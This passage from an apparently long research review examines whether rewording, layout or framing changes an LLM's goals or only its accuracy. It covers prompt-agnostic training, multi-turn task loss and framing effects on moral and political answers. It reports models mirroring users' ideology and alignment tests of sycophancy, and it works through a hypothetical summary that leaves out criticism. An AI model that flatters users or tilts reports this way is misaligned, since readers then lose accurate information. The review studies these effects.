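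All three results are compatible with a model that identifies the task in much the same way under different wordings but also retains features of the wording that affect which words it produces. This reading is tentative because none of the studies was designed to test it. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters in Liu and Chu's study, 8 billion in Davidson and colleagues', and 13 billion in the classification study.

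### Training a model to ignore the phrasing

If models use form because it is informative in their training text, training them on text where it is uninformative should weaken the effect. Sadrieh's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), compared several ways of doing this on two Llama and two Qwen base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets, most with several human-written prompt templates, and tested them on 11 datasets of kinds not seen in training. The main score measured how much the model's written answer overlapped with the reference answer.

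Sadrieh first asked whether some phrasings are simply worse than others. For each test, the thesis compares two gaps. The global gap is the difference between the average scores of the best and worst phrasings. The local gap takes the best and worst score for each question separately and averages the differences. The interaction share is then

1 − (global gap / local gap).

The share is zero if one phrasing is best for every question and another is always worst, because the two gaps are then equal. In the earlier example, where two formats' totals differed by 80 questions, the share would be zero if only 80 results changed and 88% (1 − 80/680) if 680 did.

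The table shows the interaction share on three of the tests, and the average over all 11:

| Test | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, hardest round (does one statement follow from another?) | 77% | 77% | 88% | 60% |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 80% | 78% | 93% | 51% |
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest continuation) | 21% | 7% | 18% | 15% |
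| Average of 11 tests | 57% | 53% | 66% | 41% |

The average across the four models is 54%. Sadrieh describes this as the share of per-example variability that comes from the interaction between phrasing and question. Strictly, it is a share of the gap between best and worst, not of the variance, and testing more phrasings tends to widen the local gap. But the number of phrasings can't fully explain the result, because another test with 15 phrasings had a share of only 15% on Qwen3 8B.

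So more than half of the gap comes from phrasings that help with some questions and hurt with others. This is a problem for searching for one good prompt, since no single phrasing would be best for every question. It also counts against the simplest Bayesian explanation, which predicts that a layout that led a model to expect a more careful author should improve its answers to nearly all questions, as in the example of experts and amateurs.

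Sadrieh then studied training on several phrasings of the same example by computing a separate gradient for each phrasing. A gradient specifies how to adjust every parameter to make the right answer more probable. For 57% of the parameters in Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients of at least two phrasings called for adjustments in opposite directions. Averaging the gradients, as is standard, lost about a fifth of their size through cancellation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gradients conflicted on 63% of the parameters.

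The 57% is well below what unrelated gradients would produce. If the gradients from five phrasings, about the number in a typical dataset, were unrelated, at least two would disagree on about 94% of parameters, and averaging all five would shrink the gradient by about 55%. The gradients therefore mostly agreed. Their average similarity, which Sadrieh puts at 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, also supports this. The gradients did still disagree, most strongly in the early layers, which Sadrieh suggests are closest to the surface form of the prompt.

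The thesis introduces two methods for resolving the conflict, which adapt techniques for merging separately trained models. The method called Prompt-TIES works as follows:

1. Compute one gradient for each phrasing of the same examples.
2. In each gradient, set the smallest 20% of the entries to zero.
3. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries across phrasings and note whether the total is positive or negative.
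4. Average only the entries that have the same sign as the total, and use the result to update the parameter.

Suppose that five phrasings give one parameter the entries +0.6, +0.5, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, and that step 2 removes the −0.1 because it is small. The sum of the rest is positive (+0.9), so the method averages only the three positive entries and gets +0.43, whereas ordinary averaging of all five gives +0.16. The method's result is closer to the majority because it leaves out the −0.4. The other method, Prompt-DARE, removes a random 20% of the entries instead of the smallest and enlarges the rest to compensate.

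On the two smallest models, both methods roughly halved the variance of the score across phrasings, to about 0.06, counting only questions the model could answer under at least one phrasing. If answers were scored as right or wrong and every question had the same variance, the share of phrasings answered correctly would have risen from about 86% to about 94%. The smaller Qwen model became more accurate, while the smaller Llama lost some accuracy. The overall gap between the best and worst phrasing hardly shrank, because the methods mainly reduced variation within individual questions.

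However, a model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the small Llama had been especially unstable. After Prompt-TIES, it gave the same answer to four of them under every phrasing, but at least one of those answers was wrong.

The advantage disappeared in the two 8B models. To save computing power, Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Earlier work on merging models suggests that LoRA updates do not line up parameter by parameter, which would prevent a method that compares signs in this way from working. Sadrieh didn't test the methods on an 8B model with all of its parameters trained, so it is unclear whether they failed because of LoRA or because of the models' size.

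The simple method of mixing all the phrasings at random into the training data gave the best average accuracy on three of the four models, though adding phrasings helped less and less as their number grew. Two more elaborate methods added a penalty during training. One penalised a model for giving different probabilities under different phrasings, and the other for having hidden states that were no closer for two phrasings of the same question than for different questions. Both methods mostly achieved their immediate aim on familiar tasks, but neither made the models reliably steadier across phrasings on new ones.

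Liu and Chu's explanation is that equivalent prompts give different answers because their hidden states are far apart. If so, pulling the states together should make the answers agree, but the penalty on hidden states did not have this effect. In a follow-up on the two small models, Sadrieh applied the penalty at the last word of the prompt, just before the answer. The hidden states of equivalent prompts became much closer than those of different questions, but the answers became no steadier, and the accuracy of the smaller Qwen fell by 4.4 points. The distance between hidden states therefore seems to be more a symptom of sensitivity than its cause, at least in models of this size.

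Even after the best training, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst phrasings was 34% to 57% of its average score. The tests were mostly classification and short answers, and the thesis did not include reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good responses. Commercial developers rely on it heavily, so these results provide little evidence of how far training could reduce the gap in a frontier model.

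### Are larger models steadier?

Larger models are usually steadier across phrasings, but how much steadier depends on the comparison. In the thesis, the variance across phrasings was below 0.03 for the best 8B models, less than half that of the best small models. The average gap between the best and worst phrasings narrowed from 0.29 for the small Llama to 0.22 for the large one. The gap widened from the small Qwen to the large one, although Sadrieh suspects that a difference in how the large Qwen was trained distorted its results. Because the small and large models were trained differently, the differences between them can't be attributed to size alone.

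Older results are less encouraging. In 2024, Cao and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 performed better on average than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher, at 0.156 compared with 0.133. The larger model scored 9.4% with its worst prompts and about 55% with its best. The newer comparisons already described are also mixed. A 70B Llama was hardly steadier than an 8B one when the separator changed, but it lost far less accuracy when the prompt was padded, and larger models were less sensitive in the study of 50 open models.

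The Bayesian argument may explain why larger models are less sensitive to form on some tests but not on others. Form has most influence when the content of the prompt leaves a model uncertain, because a small change in form can then decide between several plausible answers. A larger model is more certain about school-level maths, so such changes rarely alter its answer, but on harder questions it may be as uncertain as a small model is on easy ones. This would also explain why recent commercial models hardly vary on factual statements but still vary when they rate the coherence of a summary. Coherence has no precise definition, so greater ability doesn't remove the uncertainty, and more scale may not remove the effect of wording.

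## Does a reworded prompt change the goal or only the success in reaching it?

When a reworded prompt lowers a model's score, the model may be doing the same task less well or doing a different task. To tell which, a tester has to look at which mistakes the model makes and whether they go away when the task gets easier or the prompt gets clearer.

### A summary with the criticism missing

Suppose a safety report makes 20 points about a building, 6 of them criticisms, and a user writes "Please summarise this report". When the user pastes the report as plain paragraphs, the summary mentions all 20 points. When the user pastes it as a bulleted list, the summary leaves out exactly the 6 criticisms. When the user pastes it as a table, the summary also leaves out 6 points, but they have nothing obvious in common. A tester who only counts points gives each of the last two summaries 14 out of 20.

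If the model left out six points at random, it would leave out exactly the six criticisms about once in 38,760 attempts. "Leave out the criticism" therefore predicts the summary of the bulleted report far better than "mention everything, with some slips". The tester should fix the candidate objectives in advance, because the points differ in so many ways (length, position, whether they contain a number) that any six omissions will often share some feature. The tester should also examine each summary separately, because if a model omitted only criticism in half of its runs and only praise in the other half, the pooled omissions could look random.

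A model can consistently leave out criticism by mistake. If an inspector's report puts the criticism at the end, a model that stops too early will omit it even if it isn't aiming for a favourable summary. Reordering the report's points and running the prompt again would show whether this is the cause.

A more direct check on ability is to make the task easier, for example by cutting the report to five points, two of them critical. If the model now covers everything in the table but still drops the two criticisms from the bulleted list, the report's length explains the earlier omissions from the table but not those from the list. The tester can also ask the model only to list the criticisms, following Everitt and colleagues' idea of testing the parts of a task separately. But a difference that disappears on an easy task doesn't prove a lapse, because a model whose objective was a short summary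 would also cover every point of a short report.

Then the tester can add one clarifying sentence, as in the example of the tidied folder. Here it might be "The reader will decide whether the building is safe to open." It is better to state the purpose than to write "include every criticism", because a model whose objective was a flattering summary could obey that order and still play the criticisms down. Used together, the easier task and the added sentence separate explanations that neither could separate alone:

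| Explanation for the missing points | On an easier task | After a sentence stating the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a different objective | Mostly still missing | Mostly still missing |
| The model misread the request | Mostly still missing | Mostly restored |
| The model lacked the ability | Mostly restored | Mostly still missing |

Real cases will be less clear-cut than this, and the claim that a layout gives the model a different objective has implications for other tasks. If the bulleted layout gives the model the objective of writing a favourable summary, then a request for a headline or a recommendation in the same layout should also produce something favourable.

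### When the instruction changes and the behaviour does not

There is also evidence of the opposite problem, where a prompt's content changed but the model's behaviour stayed much the same. The invariance condition in the content claim doesn't rule this out, since a model that ignored its prompts entirely would satisfy it. Such a model would still be a counterexample to the broader idea that prompts supply goals. Two well-known results from 2021 and 2022 suggest that the models of the time partly ignored what their prompts said.

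Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompt templates for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some described the task properly, some asked for a different task, such as judging whether a text was sports news, and some contained only an irrelevant remark. Models learned the task about as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. This is less surprising given that the models also received up to 256 labelled examples, which show what the task is.

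The results without examples are harder to explain away. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both when the prompt asked "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence and when it asked "Is that grammatically correct?" If the model had judged grammar, it would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%, since all the sentences were grammatical. Webson and Pavlick rejected the explanation that the models simply ignored their prompts, because accuracy varied between types of template. The answer words had a particularly large effect. A small model trained on 32 examples scored 22 points lower when "no" had to mean that the second sentence followed and "yes" that it did not.

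People do better with irrelevant instructions than Webson and Pavlick assumed. In a follow-up study, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave similar prompts to online workers. When only a complaint about English grammar separated the two sentences, people gave the correct answer for an inference task 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for T0++. Inference seems to be a sensible guess when a prompt contains two sentences and no usable instruction.

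For misleading instructions, Webson and colleagues chose sentences for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers. In one item, a passage explains that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the question is whether it shares many words with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes for shared words and no for inference, so a respondent's answer indicates which task they are doing. A respondent who understood the instruction but often made mistakes would give a mixture of answers, some matching the stated task and some matching inference.

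When the instruction was misleading, people did the task it stated. T0++ and a similar model, Flan-T5, tended to do inference anyway, judging whether the second sentence followed from the first, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people but inconsistent. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 gave the answer for inference every time. Each misleading instruction had only five sentence pairs, so the figures for single instructions are rough. Still, the objective "judge whether the second sentence follows" predicts T0++'s answers better than the instruction does.

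Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 worked examples of a classification or multiple-choice task and replaced the correct answers with random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Other changes that kept each input paired with an answer often lowered scores more. Using unrelated sentences as the inputs lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and using random English words as the answers lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the answer directly. When the examples no longer paired inputs with answers, models did about as well as with no examples, or worse.

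Min and colleagues infer that a model may ignore the task that the examples define and rely on what it learned in pretraining. This inference calls for caution. The paper's 12 models are six models, each used in two ways. Several set-ups did little better than guessing on many datasets even when the examples had correct answers, so wrong answers could not lower their accuracy much. Min and colleagues also report a gap of nearly 14 points between correct and wrong answers for one model on a set of financial sentences.

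Random answers also do not define a different task. A person who saw film reviews with half the labels wrong would probably guess that the task was to judge sentiment and blame the errors on carelessness. Flipped labels are a better test because they define a consistent rule that conflicts with the familiar one. Recent studies of small models disagree about the result. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swapped "positive" and "negative" in the examples and concludes that small models cannot flip their labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, some with just over a billion parameters, could learn flipped labels on text-understanding tasks. But it measures how much a model gains from the examples, so a model might count as learning the flipped rule and still often give the ordinary label.

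Larger recent models can use the content of examples when the task is unfamiliar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models read a walk through a made-up graph and had to predict which node lay two steps to the right. With its reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1-Terra got over 80% right after 32 worked examples. The closed models did clearly better with the real walk than with a shuffled one. The examples were all correct, so the experiment doesn't show what these models would do with examples that contradicted a familiar task.

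### How gaps in a prompt let form decide

Most real prompts are neither misleading nor random. They are incomplete, and the model has to fill in what the user left out. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, express this by splitting the probability of a response into two factors:

P(response | context) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | context),

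where the sum runs over everything that the user might want. The first factor measures execution, meaning how well the model does a task once it has identified it. The second measures inference, meaning how likely the model is to identify each possible task from the text. A lapse in ability belongs to execution, while a misreading belongs to inference.

As the Bayesian account predicts, a prompt's form affects inference most when its content leaves it unclear what the user wants. In the building example, suppose the model can write any kind of summary well, and bulleted lists are twice as common in text that omits criticism as in text that includes it. If the request alone makes it 50% likely that the user wants the criticism, the bullets lower this to 33%. If the request alone makes it 99% likely, the bullets lower it only to 98%.

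*What Prompts Don't Say* shows how often models meet users' requirements without being told them. Its prompts asked models to explain changes to code, give travel advice or write product descriptions, and each stated 10 of the 20 requirements for the task. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a short summary, but 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

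On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it unstated. Inability explains very little of this drop, since models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt.

The models' guesses also depended on the rest of the prompt. The rate at which a model met a requirement varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the gap was much larger, at 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. But these prompts differed in which other requirements they stated, so they differed in content as well as form. The experiment shows that details with no direct bearing on a question can affect how a model guesses at what the prompt leaves out. Layout seems likely to have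 the same effect, though the experiment did not test this.

Updating the model can also change how it fills gaps in an unchanged prompt. When the researchers moved a prompt to a newer model in the same family, 5.9% of unstated requirements dropped by more than 20 points, almost twice the rate for stated ones. GPT-4o's August 2024 version was 48% less likely than its May version to make its answers easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this. A developer who saw only the new outputs might think the model had misunderstood the prompt, but the prompt had never included the requirement.

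Models can miss requirements even when the prompt states them all. With 19 requirements in one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Adding a clarifying sentence can show whether a model misread a request, but this test is limited because a long list of clarifications can cause new lapses.

### The same task in one message or in several

A user can also state everything, but over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, designed an experiment that separates the cost of this from the cost of rewording. An earlier version, Laban and Hayashi's *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), illustrates it with a maths problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The researchers split the problem into five short statements, beginning with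 the question of how long he needs. Each model then worked under three conditions:

- In the full condition, the model received the original problem in one message.
- In the concatenated condition, it received the five statements as bullet points in one message.
- In the sharded condition, another model played the user and revealed at most one statement per message.

The gap between the full and concatenated conditions is the cost of rewording, and the gap between the concatenated and sharded conditions is the cost of delivery in pieces. Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, with ten runs of each instruction. The table shows how much of its score in the full condition each model kept:

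| Model | Reworded, in one message | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 65% |
| Average of 15 models | 95% | 61% |

Rewording lowered scores by about 5% of the original, and delivering the prompt in pieces lowered them by a further 34%. Small models lost more from rewording, which agrees with the earlier evidence on paraphrases. Some effects on single tasks were larger than the averages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to lose nothing from rewording on average, but its score on database queries fell from 93.9 to 81.5, while its score on captions for tables rose from 45.6 to 53.3.

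Laban and colleagues compared good runs with bad ones to find out whether the models had lost the ability to do the tasks. For each instruction, aptitude is the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th. Aptitude was 16% lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition, and unreliability was 112% higher. This is good evidence that the models could still do most of the tasks, but the measures exaggerate the contrast. Four of the six tasks are scored as pass or fail, and on these a model needs only about two successes in ten runs for full aptitude. A drop from ten successes to eight can raise unreliability from zero to its maximum.

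The sharded condition changes the content of the prompt, because by the last message the conversation contains the model's own earlier replies as well as every statement. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to give complete answers too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on those answers when the user corrects them. The effect of these earlier answers is visible in an extra condition, where the simulated user restated everything in one final message after a sharded conversation. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when a similar list was the only message.

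A clear statement of the whole task therefore failed to correct many of the errors. That would suggest a different objective in the building example, but a simpler explanation here is that the model is still working from its initial guess about the problem. The same model usually succeeds in a fresh conversation, and Laban and colleagues recommend starting one. Warning models that the user would reveal the task in stages raised scores by only about 1%.

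According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average accuracy loss fell from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Liu and colleagues also found large losses, even though they revealed the pieces in a logical order. On four of the six tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%. They then had another model turn each conversation into one complete request, using rules learned from earlier failures, and gave the model under test only that request. This recovered 20 to 24 points, between half and two thirds of the loss. A tool that stored facts from the conversation and reminded the model of them recovered only 3 points for GPT-4o mini, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.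 One learned rule was to take details from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, which fits the idea that those replies mislead the model.

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem alone, because the conversation lacks the information that would identify the user's intent. The early messages do lack it, but the simulated user has revealed everything by the last one. Two training studies also count against the argument. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters could teach themselves to close the performance gap between getting a task over several messages and getting it in one. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory in place of the whole conversation. They trained only on school-level maths problems,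 yet the models also improved on harder maths and on questions about long documents. This training can't have taught the models much about long documents, so they probably already had most of the necessary ability and had been applying it to the wrong version of the task.

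## Do the values and choices a model expresses change with the form of the question?

Most of the tests described so far had a right answer, so a lower score under a new wording could always mean that the model did the task worse. That explanation mostly doesn't apply to questions about values. If a model approves of assisted dying when the options come in one order and disapproves when they come in another, the reversal looks more like a change in what it favours than a mistake. Agents often face such choices, since instructions rarely specify whose interests come first.

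A reversal can still have other causes. It may be chance, or the model may reach the same judgment both times but express it badly, for example because it tends to write "no" whatever the question. The model may also have no view, so that almost anything could change its answer. That would be evidence against a stable objective on the matter, but it would not show that the new form had replaced one objective with another. A model's answers may not match its behavior either, since a model that says it values honesty may still mislead people.

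### Answers that followed the labels

Some of the early reversals were almost total. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of psychology surveys about a thousand times each. Asked for its political orientation, the model called itself conservative in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the answer options, it called itself liberal in 99.3%. The same survey also asked which concerns matter in moral judgement, such as loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. There the model gave answers typical of the political right whether it had called itself liberal or conservative. It seems to have chosen the label by its position in the list, and its more detailed answers didn't follow that label.

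In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models a popular online quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The quiz has four options, none of them neutral. When the prompt listed the options without requiring a choice, even the most compliant of ten models failed to choose on about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never chose. Most of the evasive replies said that an AI can't have opinions. Adding "You have to pick one of the four options" produced many more answers from some models, but the answers depended on how the prompt forced the choice. The models took different positions again in open-ended replies.

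Forcing a model to choose changes what the prompt asks for, so those results are only loosely relevant to the content claim. A closer test used ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view" in place of "What is your opinion". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across them on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 14. These counts are high partly because ten versions give a model many chances to switch, and because the researchers ran the models at temperature 0, which can exaggerate sensitivity. Both models stayed in the same quarter of the quiz's political map (economically left, socially libertarian) under every version, although they moved within it by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions on the map.

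Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested language models on scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. An earlier study had concluded that language models have preferences in these scenarios, some of them similar to people's. When Oh and Demberg renamed the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the apparent preferences of a small Llama 2 model almost entirely reversed.

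With the new labels, however, the model nearly always answered "(B)" or gave no usable answer, so it had not acquired the opposite values. The scenarios in the earlier study also put some kinds of people under one label more often than the other, so a model that always chose "(B)" would appear to care about age or status. When Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios, some models had no significant preference on several dimensions. The reversal is therefore good evidence that this Llama model had little or no view about whom to spare, and that the earlier study had mistaken a labelling habit for a set of values.

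### Separating the verdict from the answer

Newer models seem to have views on moral questions, but a yes/no question can hide them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) collected 1.35 million answers to twenty moral dilemmas from ten models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" and "no" to "Do you oppose?", or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, tended to answer "no" to both.

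Huang varied each feature of the question separately to find the cause. Printing "no" before "yes" shows whether a model favours a position on the page. Using A and B as the answers, and varying what each letter means, shows whether it favours agreeing with whatever statement it is given. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Sonnet 4.5's pull was 0.91, of which 0.70 was toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last. These figures are less certain than the others because some of its answers were unreadable. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a pull of only 0.08 on the ordinary yes/no test, but a pull of 0.42 toward affirming whichever statement the question contained.

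The models also rated each course of action on numerical scales, with 24 variations of the scale and its wording. From these ratings Huang calculated a stance θ for each dilemma: the average rating of the course with the best overall consequences, minus the average rating of the course that keeps to a moral rule. The stance runs from −1 to 1. It varied by only about 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent versions of the rating question, far less than the pull that the yes/no form could exert. A simple formula connects the two:

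p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose a model has a pull toward "yes" of strength m, and s measures how gradually its answers change as its stance, θ, changes. With made-up values of m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a model that leans only slightly toward the course with the best consequences (θ = 0.1) endorses it 88% of the time when "yes" stands for that course (p₊) and 27% when "no" does (p₋). If the model leans strongly (θ = 0.9), the figures are 99.8% and 95%. The same pull reverses a weak preference but barely affects a strong one, and Huang's data showed this pattern.

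Huang then let the models state in their own words what they would do, and had two other models record each decision. The models committed to one course of action in 97.5% of replies. In more than 22,000 cases where both recorders found a commitment, the two never recorded opposite decisions. For the typical model, the recorded decisions correlated at 0.87 with the stance from the numerical ratings.

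This is probably the best evidence that a model can hold a consistent position even when its answers vary. But it comes from twenty familiar dilemmas that may well have been in the models' training data. The recorders' agreement means that each reply was clear. Huang kept the story text fixed, so the agreement doesn't show whether a reworded dilemma would get the same reply. Even with a correlation of 0.87, a stance that is close to zero could reverse.

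### New wording or new information

Many experiments on framing change more than the form of the question. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested two kinds of change side by side, on ten models and ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In the first, they changed only a politically loaded term, writing "illegal immigrants" in one version and "undocumented migrants" in the other. In the second, they built opposing assumptions into the question, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow.

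Changing a prompt's terms or its assumptions moved the models toward the side that the prompt favoured, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues call ideological mimicry. On a five-point scale, the average gap between responses to opposing versions of a prompt was 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for assumptions. Changing only the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of paired comparisons for seven open models and in 4.2% for three commercial ones. Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed in at most 0.9%.

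The two versions in the experiment with assumptions assert different things, so it does not test the content claim. The experiment with terms is a borderline case, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms are not strictly equivalent, and a competent reader would learn something from either, if only about the person asking. In a third experiment, they told the models outright that the user was liberal or conservative. Answers for the two kinds of user differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model.

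A single objective, agreeing with the user, would explain all three results. A model with this objective would express different opinions to different people while pursuing the same goal. The experiments do not establish that this is the cause, because associations between terms and opinions in the training text could also produce the first two results. But they illustrate why a change in a model's stated opinion is weak evidence of a change in its goal.

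van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither. The researchers then made several kinds of change. Small edits removed a sentence, altered a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Retellings put the story in the third person, or kept the first person and dropped the forum's jargon. In a further test, the judging instructions moved from the user's message to the system prompt, with the same wording. The first column of figures gives the share of disputes on which three identical runs did not all agree, and the others give the share of verdicts that changed:

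| Model | Identical runs not unanimous | Small edits | Retelling | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21.0% |

Small edits probably change a few verdicts in a hundred beyond chance, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that their effect was mostly within the noise floor. The edits changed 7.5% of verdicts on average and the noise floor was 8.3%, but these numbers are not comparable, because three runs are more likely to disagree among themselves than one new run is to depart from their majority. If a model chooses between two verdicts and three runs of the same prompt are not unanimous on 8.3% of disputes, a new run should depart from the majority verdict on only about 3% to 6% of them. Some of the edits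 also altered the facts slightly, so even the small effect that remains is not purely due to form.

The retellings had a much larger effect, but a careful human judge might also treat a neutral report differently from someone's own account of a quarrel. Moving the instructions is the purest change of form in the table, but the striking 39% figure for GPT-4.1 comes from 100 disputes drawn equally from the four kinds of verdict. That gave extra weight to disputes where the model blamed everyone or no one, and those verdicts were by far the least stable.

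In another condition, the models saw only the story, with no instruction to judge it. Verdicts blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2% as the models shifted to supportive advice. The change in behaviour was large and systematic, but removing the request for a verdict changed the prompt's content as well as its form.

A model whose answers stay the same under one kind of change to the prompt may not be as steady under another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model that learned from rewards for its own moral arguments. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before this training and 6.6% after it. But the rate at which the model accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

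### Rewordings that changed little

Some careful tests have found almost no effect of wording on choices. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a tendency they call Protection Mode, which is putting a person or animal in little danger ahead of an object about to suffer real damage. In one scenario, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-reader falls in beside it, and the model must say whether it would first lead out the dog or pick up the e-reader. Across 285 such prompts, four human raters always chose the object, while all nine models chose the person or animal at least some of the time.

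To check that this didn't depend on wording, Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite every prompt, keeping the facts, the numbers and the order of the two actions. Two other models then compared each rewrite with the original, and the researchers dropped any rewrite that either model faulted, which left 262. Four models answered each rewrite four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal:

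| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% | 12% | −3 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17% | 19% | +2 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 16% | −1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 79% | 73% | −6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, as do those for a second measure, the share of prompts on which a model chose the person or animal at least once in four tries. Changing the content had far larger effects. When the researchers altered ten scenarios so that the person or animal was the one in danger, the same four models put it first in 95% to 100% of answers. In a separate group of four models, inserting a sentence about the priority of living things into a model's reasoning raised such choices by 19 to 38 points.

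The result supports the content claim, within limits. The interval for Jev is wide enough to include a large effect, and a nine-point rise for GLM would increase its original rate by half. These are also total rates, which can stay the same even when individual answers change. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to the rewrites they tested.

Alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users would want, have been checked less in this way. In July 2026, a group of trainees on an AI safety course spent five days varying the prompts in three such tests. The tests measured honesty, sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user), and whether a model tries to persuade people when asked to. The trainees made 26 variations of each prompt, with changes such as typos, formatting and tone, and ran them on 14 models of very different ability.

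The same variation made one model behave better and another worse, and a model that reacted on one test often did not on another. The trainees had expected larger models to be steadier and deeper changes of wording to matter more, but found no clear trend in either case. On the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score moved more under the variations than between repeats of the original prompt. On the other two tests, most models' scores also moved more than chance would suggest, but the pattern was much less clear.

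The honesty and persuasion tests used only two original prompts each, and the sycophancy test used three. The trainees ran each original 20 times but each variation only four times, so a variation's score on a pass/fail test could change only in steps of 25 percentage points. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, which left little room for change in one direction. Only presenting the request as hypothetical had a consistent effect. It raised sycophancy, mostly in the weaker models, but it arguably changes the content of the prompt, since it tells the model that nobody will act on the answer. The project gives a reason to run larger studies but hardly any evidence about how large an effect form alone has.

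### People are swayed by framing too

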